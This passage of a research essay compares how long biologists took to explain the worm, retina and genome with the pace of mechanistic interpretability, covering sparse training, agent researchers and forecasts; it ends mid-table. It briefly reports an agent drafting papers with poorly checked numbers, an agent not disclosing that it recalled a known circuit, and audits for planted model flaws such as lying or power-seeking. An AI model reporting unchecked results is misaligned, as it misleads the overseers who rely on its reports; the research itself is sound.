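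The result depends on how s and t vary together. If they were never extreme at the same time, the mixed neurons would need smaller constants and could become more efficient than separate ones. Whittington and Dorrell therefore expect separate neurons only for some tasks.

They also describe a small artificial network that sorts four points into two classes in one of two ways. When a gap in one dimension clearly separates the classes, the network uses two neurons that detect the gap. When the gap is small, it uses four neurons, one for each point. A researcher could tell which method the network was using by looking at single neurons. They calculate that differences in energy can explain the switch between methods.

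If they are right, energy limits would help explain why Pope found brains more readable than artificial networks. But their best examples come from brain areas involved in navigation, memory and planning, and they describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated". In vision, researchers often don't know the algorithm a group of neurons uses, or even exactly what task it performs.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

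An evolved system can also work in ways that its wiring diagram doesn't show. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure 100 logic cells on a real chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one without the clock that normally synchronizes a digital circuit. After about 5,000 generations it did so almost perfectly.

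Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Some had no path of connections to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. They probably acted through physical side effects, such as electrical interference between neighbouring cells. The circuit also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

Engineers design digital circuits so that such effects don't matter, but Thompson's algorithm selected whatever worked on that particular chip. The worm's wireless signals pose a similar problem for anyone who relies on its connectome. Trained networks are easier to read in this respect, because one unit can affect another only through the network's known operations.

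### The same skull from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares an evolved network with a trained one that produces the same picture, a skull. The evolved network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose which to breed. Each image came from a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. A researcher can run such a network on every pixel and display each neuron's complete behaviour as an image.

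The team rearranged the evolved network into layers without changing what it computed. They then took a network with the same layout but random weights and trained it by gradient descent until its skull image looked identical to the evolved network's.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different neurons handled features such as the eyes and mouth. Adjusting one weight could change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and adjusting any single weight distorted the skull in a meaningless way.

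Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate pieces do work that one shared piece could do, and entangled because a change to one feature disturbs others. The disorder remained when the researchers described the network's activity along different directions, which can make a network with superposition look tidy.

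The result doesn't show that evolution generally produces tidier networks than gradient descent, because only the trained network had a fixed target. Picbreeder's visitors followed whatever looked interesting instead of aiming for a skull, and they may have favoured networks whose offspring varied in sensible ways. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a fixed target to produce fractured networks too, which would fit the tangled circuits that Kashtan and Alon evolved under a fixed goal.

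It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models, which learn from a huge variety of text instead of one picture. As evidence of fracture, the paper reports that GPT-3 correctly added up some pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese every time. But a model with a single adding mechanism could make that mistake if the wrong numbers reached the mechanism. Gradient descent can also produce compact mechanisms, such as the rotations that small networks use for modular addition.

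### Training networks to be easier to read

Developers can change how they train a network, whereas biologists can't rerun the worm's evolution with a higher penalty on wiring. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed training to limit the number of connections. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 ended up non-zero. In the earlier example, a limit of one non-zero weight would rule out the solution that splits the job between two weights.

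The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. It has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark and another records which type it is. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the type to the end of the text.

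Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages the output of an "open bracket" detector over all the preceding text. For example, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single open bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the explanation of one model's circuit helped predict a weakness in others.

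Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they examined by hand. But they chose tasks that looked simple, and two of the circuits were less cleanly separated from the rest of the model than the third.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models gave a better trade-off, but the team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect to train a leading model this way. They suggest building interpretable models up to about GPT-3's ability and looking for the same circuits in ordinary models.

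### What later work found

In February 2026, Jacob Drori reported a replication in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits in his tests too, but the circuits did not always show how the full model worked. One model completed sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". It could do this by matching Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. Drori's search used only sentences in which the two people's genders differ, and both rules work on those.

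The search often returned a circuit that followed the second rule. But the full model was right 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that rule. The search even found about 30 nodes that performed a nonsense task, answering "is" after male names and "when" after female ones.

Drori blamed the search method, not sparse training. He also set removed parts to zero, whereas OpenAI's team replaced them with their average values, and he later thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits. His results therefore don't refute OpenAI's explanations, but they show that finding a small circuit that performs a task is not enough evidence of how the model does it.

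In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task in advance. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered. A weight passed if its rule reliably accounted for most of its effect on new text. About 15 and 10 per cent of the non-zero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helped, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description.

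Developers can also limit how many neurons are active instead of how many weights there are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active at once. A language model then described what activated each of 100 neurons and used the description to pick out new examples. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

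In 14 of 15 further tests, Korznikov and colleagues reproduced a prediction with 50 neurons or fewer. They searched for these circuits one prediction at a time and set the other neurons to zero, so Drori's warning applies to these circuits too.

Other researchers are trying to avoid training a new model from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that makes an existing model's attention sparse without worsening its predictions. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, leave the model as it is and approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices, A and B, whose entries are mostly zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with few connections, and researchers can remove each unit separately.

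After some further training, Yan and colleagues replaced all the attention and main processing matrices in GPT-2 small this way. They also replaced one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters. Their circuits generally needed fewer connections than those from competing methods. This makes the approach much more practical for existing models, but they mainly measured the size and effect of circuits, not whether people could understand them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists the amount of computing required and the limit of tens of millions of non-zero weights as obstacles to sparse training.

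### Is there always an explanation to find?

Even a sparse network might use concepts that people can't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these "alien concepts" and argue that interpretability depends on the assumption that they are few or unimportant. They name this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people could understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. Its weak form is that, under the same conditions, people could understand most of what is important.

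The principle applies to systems that have learned something general, because a network that has only memorised its examples may have no deeper explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true. They also do not specify which systems it covers or how to measure "most", so nobody can test it yet.

A network could also be unreadable even if it contained no alien concepts. If it handled one familiar idea in a thousand separate ways, a person might understand each way but never finish studying them all. Sparse training could reduce that kind of disorder, but it would not by itself make an alien concept understandable.

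Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a different kind of explanation, a "learning mechanics" that predicts how training proceeds and what broad properties the finished network has. Their evidence includes simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width that make the mathematics easier, and simple laws that predict performance. They also cite progress in separating the effects of training settings and behaviour that recurs across very different networks. They compare the theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and argue that the two should support each other.

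The training of sparse networks already provides a small example of such a law. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the error of 35 models with

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where M is proportional to the number of neurons in each layer's main processing block and K is the number allowed to be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the error by about 3 per cent, and making the block about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. If the law held for larger models, developers could use it to estimate the cost of a sparser network, but they would still have to study its neurons to find out what it had learned.

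## How do the timescales compare once experiments and effort are counted?

Even a network trained to be readable would take time to study, and people often estimate how much from the decades biologists needed. Calendar years are a misleading measure, because an interpretability researcher can run more experiments in an hour than a worm laboratory runs in a year. It is fairer to consider the number of experiments, then the share of biologists' time spent on them, and then the number of people involved. Several of these numbers are guesses, but we can still calculate which ones matter most.

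### How much data the worm would need

Haspel and colleagues estimated how long researchers would have to record from worms to learn how every neuron's output depends on its inputs. They assume that a neuron with a single input takes about 10 seconds. Real neurons take longer because their inputs interact. If it takes K numbers to describe how a neuron responds, the recording time is

time = c² × K × 10 seconds,

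where c is larger when the inputs are hard to tell apart. If two inputs nearly always fire together, for example, a researcher can easily measure their joint effect but not how much each contributes. Stimulating neurons at random separates such pairs, and Haspel and colleagues expect this to bring c down to about 1, or at worst 3.

They choose K = 10,000 and the worst case for c, which gives 9 × 10,000 × 10 = 900,000 seconds, or 10 seconds from each of 90,000 worms. They correctly convert this to 15,000 minutes, but then give the total as 250 days instead of 250 hours, which is a little over ten days.

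The slip hardly affects their plan, because recording takes little of the time needed for each worm. They expect one experimental setup to handle about 50,000 worms a year, so 90,000 would take 1.8 years. That is one worm every ten and a half minutes for 10 seconds of data, with most of the remaining time presumably spent moving and positioning the animals.

The choice of K matters much more. Haspel and colleagues write that nobody knows the right value, and suggest a range from 1,000 to 100,000. With c still at 3, the experiment would need 9,000 to 900,000 worms, which would take about two months to 18 years on one setup. Several setups could share the work, but even 9,000 worms is far more than the 113 that Randi and colleagues used for their signal atlas. The plan also depends on automated handling and on faster imaging than most laboratories have.

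### The same number of experiments on a network

If one intervention on a small network takes 10 milliseconds, 90,000 interventions take 15 minutes. That is 1,000 times shorter than the recording time for the worms, and about 63,000 times shorter than the 1.8 years on one setup. The comparison is rough, because a 10-second recording contains many measurements and running a network once is a different kind of experiment.

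Researchers can also avoid many of the runs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) compares activation patching with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what patching would do. Activation patching needs a separate run for each component on each input. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass per input, however many components there are. To test the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 100 prompts, a researcher would need 14,400 runs with activation patching or 300 passes with attribution patching. At 10 milliseconds per run or pass, activation patching would take about two and a half minutes and attribution patching three seconds.

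The difference is greater when researchers test every connection between components. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that finding the circuit for one prompt in GPT-2 Large took about five hours by patching connections one at a time, and less than 10 seconds with two gradient-based methods. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that gradient estimates for all the components took 0.4 seconds per prompt in GPT-2 small and 3.1 seconds in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. These estimates can be wrong, and the paper's correction almost tripled the time they took. Still, all the paper's experiments together took about 25 hours on one GPU.

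Descriptions of features are also fairly cheap. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates that describing every feature in one collection for GPT-2 would cost about $65 with one language model, or $1,088 with a larger one. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) estimates that describing a feature and checking the description costs about 2.35 cents. An average prompt produced 4,188 feature activations in a small Llama model, so doing this for all of them could cost up to $98. The paper's method selects at most 100 of them, reducing the cost to $2.35 or less.

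Some steps are much slower. *FADE* (2025), a study of how well such descriptions fit, used about 4,920 GPU-hours to find the inputs that activate each feature most strongly. That would be 26 days if all eight GPUs in the cluster ran nonstop.

### The part that does not speed up

Faster experiments shorten only the part of a project that people spend waiting for experiments. If that part is a share p of the total time T, and experiments become s times faster, the new time is

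T × [(1 − p) + p/s].

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it. The table applies the law to a problem that took biologists 50 years.

| Share limited by experiments | Experiments 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 27.5 years | 25.0 years | 25.0 years |
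| p = 0.8 | 14.0 years | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |
| p = 0.98 | 5.9 years | 1.0 year | 1.0 year |

The estimated time is almost the same whether experiments on networks are 1,000 or 63,000 times faster than experiments on worms. The value of p matters a great deal, because it can change the estimate from 25 years to one.

Some worm researchers would put p high. Haspel and colleagues blame missing data for the failure to simulate the worm, and The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues that the existing datasets are too small for a model of the whole animal. The datasets also come from different animals, so information about molecules, wiring and activity is hard to combine. Both articles propose collecting more data, with a simulation as the first goal. The value of p is probably lower if the goal is to explain the algorithm, because someone still has to explain why a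 successful simulation works, as with the Princeton group's fitted model.

The retina suggests a middle value. For about half of the 53 years up to 2016, researchers lacked the two-photon microscope they needed, and they spent part of the rest on slow experiments, so p could be well above 0.5. But faster experiments would not have given them the microscope, which somebody had to invent. The equivalent in interpretability is waiting for a new method of analysis, such as the sparse autoencoder. If time spent waiting for an invention counts as thinking, p for the retina could be well below 0.5.

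The genetic code is a better example of a high p, at least after 1961, when the main obstacle was making RNA with a chosen sequence.

Experiments in interpretability are already fast, so the field gives evidence of how long the rest of the work takes. For example, researchers needed more than three years to explain how small networks multiply. *Query Circuits* contains a smaller example. Even when given more computing, up to almost four minutes per question, a standard gradient method produced worse circuits than a new method that used paraphrases of the question and took just over two minutes.

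A p of 0.98 would mean that biologists spent only one year in 50 choosing experiments and making sense of the results. That may be possible when the goal was a map or a set of measurements, but it is hard to believe when the goal was an algorithm. Values between 0.5 and 0.8 seem more plausible, and would reduce 50 years to between 10 and 25.

The formula may still be too pessimistic, because it assumes that faster experiments don't change how much time researchers spend thinking. A researcher who can test a bad idea in a minute will spend less time developing it than one who has to wait a month.

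### Counting researcher-years

A field with 100 researchers does more in a year than a field with ten, so this section measures effort in researcher-years. One researcher-year is one person working full-time for a year. The ranges in the next table are wide because the averages are guesses rather than head counts.

| Problem | Period | Assumed average number of researchers | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
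| How the worm's nervous system produces behaviour | 1986–2026 | 100–500 | 4,000–20,000 |
| How the retina detects the direction of motion | 1963–2016 | 10–50 | 530–2,650 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 2018–2026 | 50–300 | 400–2,400 |

Publication counts can partly check estimates of the effort spent on interpretability. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey of sparse autoencoders covered 138 studies. If each study took four people three to nine months, together they took 138 to 414 researcher-years for one method applied to language. The total for the whole field is therefore probably well above 400 researcher-years.

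Funding is a less helpful measure of effort. Haspel and colleagues mention that the US BRAIN Initiative, a programme to develop tools for neuroscience, began with a multi-billion-dollar investment. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, a billion dollars pays for 5,000 researcher-years. But the programme also pays for equipment and for work on many animals, so we can infer little from its budget about the effort spent on the worm or the retina.

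On these guesses, researchers have put about as much effort into interpretability in eight years as they put into the retina problem in 53, which makes the field look older than its calendar age. However, interpretability researchers have divided their effort among many networks and behaviours, while the retina researchers spent theirs on one computation.

A field can't necessarily finish a 50-year problem quickly by hiring. The same formula applies to people as to experiments. If people can share 80 per cent of the work and the rest has to happen in order, doubling their number reduces 50 years to 50 × (0.2 + 0.8/2) = 30 years, not 25. Briggman and colleagues could not have traced the connections of the retina's starburst cells in 1990, however many people they had, because the necessary kind of electron microscopy did not exist.

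Larger groups also lose time to coordination and duplication. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and 20 people form 190. Separate laboratories may try the same thing, as three did with artificial RNA when they were competing to decipher the genetic code.

Doubling the number of researchers helps most when progress depends on someone having a good idea. If each researcher has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it in a given year, one researcher would take ten years on average, two would take 5.3 and ten would take 1.5. But researchers who have read the same papers tend to try the same ideas, as those who studied multiplication in networks did at first.

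### AI agents as interpretability researchers

Language models could speed up the thinking as well as the experiments. Researchers now build agents, in which a model chooses an experiment, runs it with software tools, reads the result and decides what to do next.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave this kind of agent circuits that people had already explained. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of parts and had to work out what each one did. It could examine which tokens an attention head attended to, patch activations and write its own prompts. Across six tasks it made 6,382 tool calls, an average of about 14 per analysis of a part.

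Its explanations were often close to the published ones but rarely matched them completely. Overall, it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results in a single request, with no ability to run experiments. Either the extra experiments added little, or the scoring failed to detect what they added.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents the narrower task of searching 131,072 sparse-autoencoder features of a Gemma language model for the one that best represented a concept, such as text in Portuguese. The best agent at telling the concept apart from similar texts scored 92.9 out of 100, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by people.

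Tan and colleagues also tested steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to bring that feature's concept into its answers. The best agent scored 31.5 on this test, and the features chosen by humans scored 57.8. The gap probably overstates the agents' weakness, because they could measure activations during the search but had no tool for trying out steering. Some of the features chosen by humans also came from a public list of features already used for steering.

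Claude Opus 5 found a feature that seemed to represent cats, tested it on the phrases "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and rejected it because it responded to the letters "cat". In the Portuguese task, the same model wrote sensible test sentences but chose a feature that responded more strongly to its English sentence than to its Portuguese one. More tests would not have helped, because the model already had the measurement that should have ruled the feature out.

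*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found a similar pattern. The stronger models usually proposed reasonable hypotheses about a circuit, but they often failed to test them properly because their plans were incomplete or their code did not run. The paper recommends using agents as assistants and keeping failed experiments visible to human reviewers.

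Other agents have worked longer with less supervision. *Pando* (2026) describes one that did interpretability research for 25.5 hours with 22 human inputs. The paper counts nine breakthroughs and reports that no human input directed the agent to any of them. But the agent had been making only small adjustments until someone encouraged it to try radical approaches. People also rewrote the evaluation program to run five times faster.

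The system in *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) studied feature absorption in sparse autoencoders. Its drafts became smoother, but the numbers in them remained poorly checked against the underlying results. The system repeatedly recommended a script to compare the numbers with the results, but kept writing without one. Its procedure improved only when it put validation before writing.

People can also train a program to do only one step of the research. *MechRL* (2026) trained an agent by trial and error to remove connections from a model until only a small circuit for a behaviour remained. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent could find circuits for new ones without a fresh search. This makes finding a circuit faster, but people or other agents still have to explain what the circuit does.

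*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that agents can investigate a model from its behaviour alone, and that current mechanistic tools, which look inside the model, have not yet clearly improved their results.

### Checking what the agents find

Haklay and colleagues found several problems with checking an agent's explanation against a published one. One is that the published explanation may be wrong or incomplete. For example, researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

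The agent may also already know the answer. When asked directly, Claude could list the attention heads in the circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John, and their roles. During its analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task. GPT-5, which judged whether the explanations matched, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent was relying on memory by mixing scrambled results into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially once the scrambled share exceeded 70 per cent, so it must have been using the results to some extent. Smaller amounts of scrambling made little difference, perhaps because the agent could still see the pattern or because it remembered the answer.

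They also tried a check that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They scored the agent's groups of heads by this standard on five tasks. The groups did better than random ones but, on average, worse than those in the published studies. The check is useful for circuits nobody has explained, but it tests only whether heads belong together, so an agent could group them correctly and still describe their job wrongly.

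If people have to do most of the checking, they will limit how much agents speed up the work. In the case where p = 0.8, fast experiments have left ten years of thinking. If agents do 70 per cent of it 100 times faster and people do the other 30 per cent at their usual speed, the work takes 10 × (0.3 + 0.7/100) = 3.1 years. If people have to do 60 per cent, it takes 6.0 years.

When agents do nearly all the thinking, experiments can become the slow part again. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) followed an agent that spent about ten weeks designing and testing image networks. Roughly 90 per cent of that time went on training networks or waiting for a free computer, so even an infinitely fast agent would have needed about nine weeks. Most interpretability experiments use existing networks and should involve much less waiting, but researchers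 who train new sparse autoencoders or sparse models would face the same limit.

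## How have forecasts of understanding fared, and what do they say about interpretability?

Any estimate of how long interpretability will take is a forecast. Biologists have made forecasts about their own field for decades, and enough of the predicted dates have passed for us to check how accurate the forecasts were.

### The promises made with the human genome

On 26 June 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the first survey of the human genome. He appeared with Francis Collins, who led the public Human Genome Project, and Craig Venter, whose company Celera had sequenced the genome separately. According to the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000), Clinton said doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "in coming years". Venter said there was "at least the potential" to reduce US cancer deaths,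 then about 2,000 a day, to zero within the audience's lifetimes.

Neither man named a year. Clinton also listed the remaining work: finishing the sequence, identifying every gene, discovering what the genes and their proteins do, and turning that knowledge into treatments. His list runs from the first stopping point, a map, to the last, repair. Only the map had a deadline, April 2003, and the project met it.

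In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) reprinted the medical forecasts he had made for 2010. They included genetic tests to predict a dozen conditions, ways to reduce the risk of several of them, and many family doctors beginning to practise genetic medicine. He judged that they had all come true, with some caveats.

But Collins was judging his own predictions, and some were easy to satisfy. For example, doctors could begin to practise genetic medicine without helping many patients. In the same article, he called the effects on clinical medicine "modest" and wrote that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Genetic studies had explained only a small fraction of the inherited risk of common diseases, so the tests could not predict much. HealthDay's *Human Genome Turns 10* quotes him as expecting most of the revolution in the next 10 to 20 years.

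The forecasts for 2020 were more demanding. In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian thought doctors would probably identify the faulty genes in every tumour and choose treatment accordingly. They also expected doctors to routinely test how patients would respond to many drugs.

About 20 years after Collins made his forecasts, GEN, a biotechnology magazine, asked specialists to assess them. Cancer doctors were routinely using genetic markers to choose some treatments, but not for every tumour. Genetic testing before prescribing drugs was still relatively rare. Collins had expected gene therapy to succeed for a few conditions by 2010, but the two US approvals that GEN lists came in 2017 and 2019. The magazine called his predictions fairly accurate overall, which seems generous for the ones about treatment.

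Some forecasts missed by much more. A newsletter in the Human Genome Project Information Archive predicted that the number of drugs would grow from about 500 in 2000 to at least 3,000 by 2020. That would have required 125 new drugs a year, but US regulators approved roughly 30. Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions* reports that Collins also forecast an average lifespan of 90 years by 2030, which now looks out of reach.

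### Where biologists were too cautious

Collins was far too cautious about the cost of sequencing. Around 2001, he predicted that sequencing a person's genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030. The company Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014, 16 years early. Collins had brought his date forward by then. Global Agenda (2003) set out the $1,000 genome as one of his institute's goals for the next decade, and in 2010 he correctly predicted it would arrive within three to five years.

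The cost of sequencing fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, which is nearly 14 halvings, or one about every nine months. When a cost keeps halving, a forecast depends heavily on the assumed rate. Another 14 halvings would take 10.5 years at nine months each, but 21 years at 18 months each.

The human sequence also arrived early. When the project began in 1990, its leaders planned to finish by 2005. Collins said at the White House that the consortium had done most of its sequencing in the previous 15 months. Researchers had spent much of the time before early 1999 making maps and improving their methods, which let them sequence much faster later. A linear extrapolation from progress up to that point would have predicted that the project needed at least as long again.

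### Simulated brains and worms

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said researchers could build a simulated human brain within ten years. He obtained about a billion euros from the European Union in 2013 for the Human Brain Project, according to Asterisk. *The limited upside of interpretability*, Park's 2022 essay, recounts that almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted the project about a year after it began. Peter Dayan of University College London called the project's main apparent goal "radically premature".

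The project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. Its goals were so vague that it is hard to judge how close it came. Park blames computational irreducibility. A simpler explanation is that nobody had yet managed to simulate a worm's 302 neurons, so nobody had the data or methods to simulate the roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

David Dalrymple, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was trying to simulate the worm and planned to stimulate individual neurons with light thousands of times, record the effects and fit a model to the results. In a 2011 comment on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he expected to finish in two to three years and would be extremely surprised if the problem was still open in 2020. When another reader asked for odds, he gave a 76 per cent chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014, and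 a 99.8 per cent chance by the start of 2020.

Forecasters often score such predictions with

score = (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Dalrymple's two forecasts scored 0.58 and 0.996. Another commenter gave a 90 per cent chance that nobody would emulate the worm's brain by 2015, because doctoral students usually take five or six years and end up far from their original goal. That forecast scored 0.01.

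Dalrymple's forecast failed partly because he stopped working on the problem. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2021 review of the worm projects, reports that he left his project in 2012 and later said that with $1 million he would not have had to cancel it then. He was roughly right about the method, since Randi and colleagues published a large set of similar experiments in 2023. But their measurements didn't produce a simulation of the whole nervous system.

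He had also thought the tools were just becoming good enough. Haspel and colleagues thought the same in 2023, and so did a researcher writing in Asterisk in 2025. The tools improved each time, but better tools have been a poor guide to when the simulation will be finished.

Stephen Larson, who coordinated OpenWorm, said in 2015 that the project was only 20 to 30 per cent of the way to where it needed to be. It had begun in 2011, so at a constant speed it would have finished between 2024 and 2031. Instead, Asterisk reports, it made no substantial progress over the next ten years. Assuming a constant speed would therefore have been too optimistic for OpenWorm, whereas the genome was sequenced sooner than that assumption would have predicted.

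| Forecast | Stopping point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome sequenced by 2005 | Map | Finished in 2003, gaps filled by 2022 |
| Genome for under $1,000 by 2030 | Map, for each person | Claimed in 2014 |
| Genetic tests to predict a dozen conditions by 2010 | Prediction | Achieved, but with limited accuracy |
| Simulated human brain by 2019 | Prediction | Not achieved |
| Simulated worm nervous system by 2014 or 2020 | Prediction | Not achieved |
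| Gene therapy for a few conditions by 2010 | Repair | Several years late |
| Treatment matched to every tumour by 2020 | Repair | Partly achieved |

In this small sample, biologists were too cautious about maps and too optimistic about most of the later stopping points. One likely reason is that a genome has a known number of bases, which a better machine can read faster, whereas each disease may need its own explanation and treatment. But most of the forecasts about maps and medicine came from one man, so the pattern may partly reflect his judgement.

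### An "MRI for AI"

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035) interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He called this an "MRI for AI". Developers would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again.

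Amodei's forecast doesn't require a full account of a model's algorithms, just as a doctor can use an MRI scan without knowing how the brain works. The forecast comes closest to the third stopping point, because researchers would have to predict from the scan how a model might misbehave. Using the results to correct the model would count as repair.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, three years before the earliest date in his bet. Either this goal requires less than the full scan he described, or Anthropic was aiming for more than he expected it to achieve by then.

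He based his optimism partly on recent progress with features and circuits. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of them. He also described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

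Developers could use such exercises to check the 2027 goal, because they know the right answer in advance. But if researchers planted 20 flaws, a method that misses 14 per cent of such flaws would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding them all (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Researchers would also learn little about kinds of flaw that nobody had thought to plant.

Interpretability probably has a long way to go, because attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into only a minority of prompts and interpretability tools have not yet clearly helped AI agents that investigate models. But these results don't directly measure how many problems Anthropic can detect, so they don't show that Anthropic will miss its goal.

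Other researchers expect less. Park expected only limited predictions and no detailed account any time soon, but mentioned gene editing as a more hopeful comparison, because biologists have learned through trial and error to predict some effects of an edit from the DNA sequence. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers, advised planning on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability "will not work out". Unlike Amodei, these critics gave no dates, so their forecasts will be harder to check.

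### Will it arrive before powerful AI?

Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, and his bet on interpretability was right, the scan would arrive three to nine years later. He supported restricting exports of advanced chips to China, partly because a lead of one or two years could give democracies time to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. By his dates, that lead would be too short unless interpretability progressed faster than he expected.

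Other dates for AI vary widely, partly because they refer to different things. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that the median expert it surveyed expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. It defined this as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An automated researcher would only have to do one of these occupations well, so both dates could be right.

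A scan that arrived between 2030 and 2035 would therefore come after OpenAI's target but well before the institute's median. For safety, the relevant date is when developers start to rely on systems whose problems they can't detect by other means, which could happen before or after either milestone. An automated researcher might speed up interpretability research.

### Forecasting from comparison cases

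People who know a plan well often underestimate how long it will take, as Dalrymple did. One remedy is to look up how long similar projects took, start from the middle of that range, and then adjust for how the new one differs. The commenter who doubted Dalrymple did this with doctoral projects, which are a good comparison because there are many of them and most have clear end dates.

The method is much weaker with only one case. In *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, jefftk (2011) used the worm to estimate the time needed to simulate a human brain. People had been working on the worm for at least 15 years, and he expected success in about ten more. He guessed that a human brain would need about 100 times as much discovery, giving 100 × (15 + 10) = 2,500 years, or 250 if early successes attracted ten times the effort. Counting from the worm's 1986 connectome would have given 3,500 or 350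 years. He acknowledged huge uncertainties. The ten years he expected the worm to take have also run out.

Biology offers more cases for interpretability, but still only a few. Suppose we use the genetic code (13 years from the double helix), the lac operon (about 20), the unexplained genes of *E. coli* (29 so far), the worm's nervous system (40 so far) and motion direction in the retina (53). A plus sign in the table marks an unfinished case. Because we don't know how long those cases will take, we can sometimes give only a range for the median.

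| Cases used | Years | Median |
|---|---|---|
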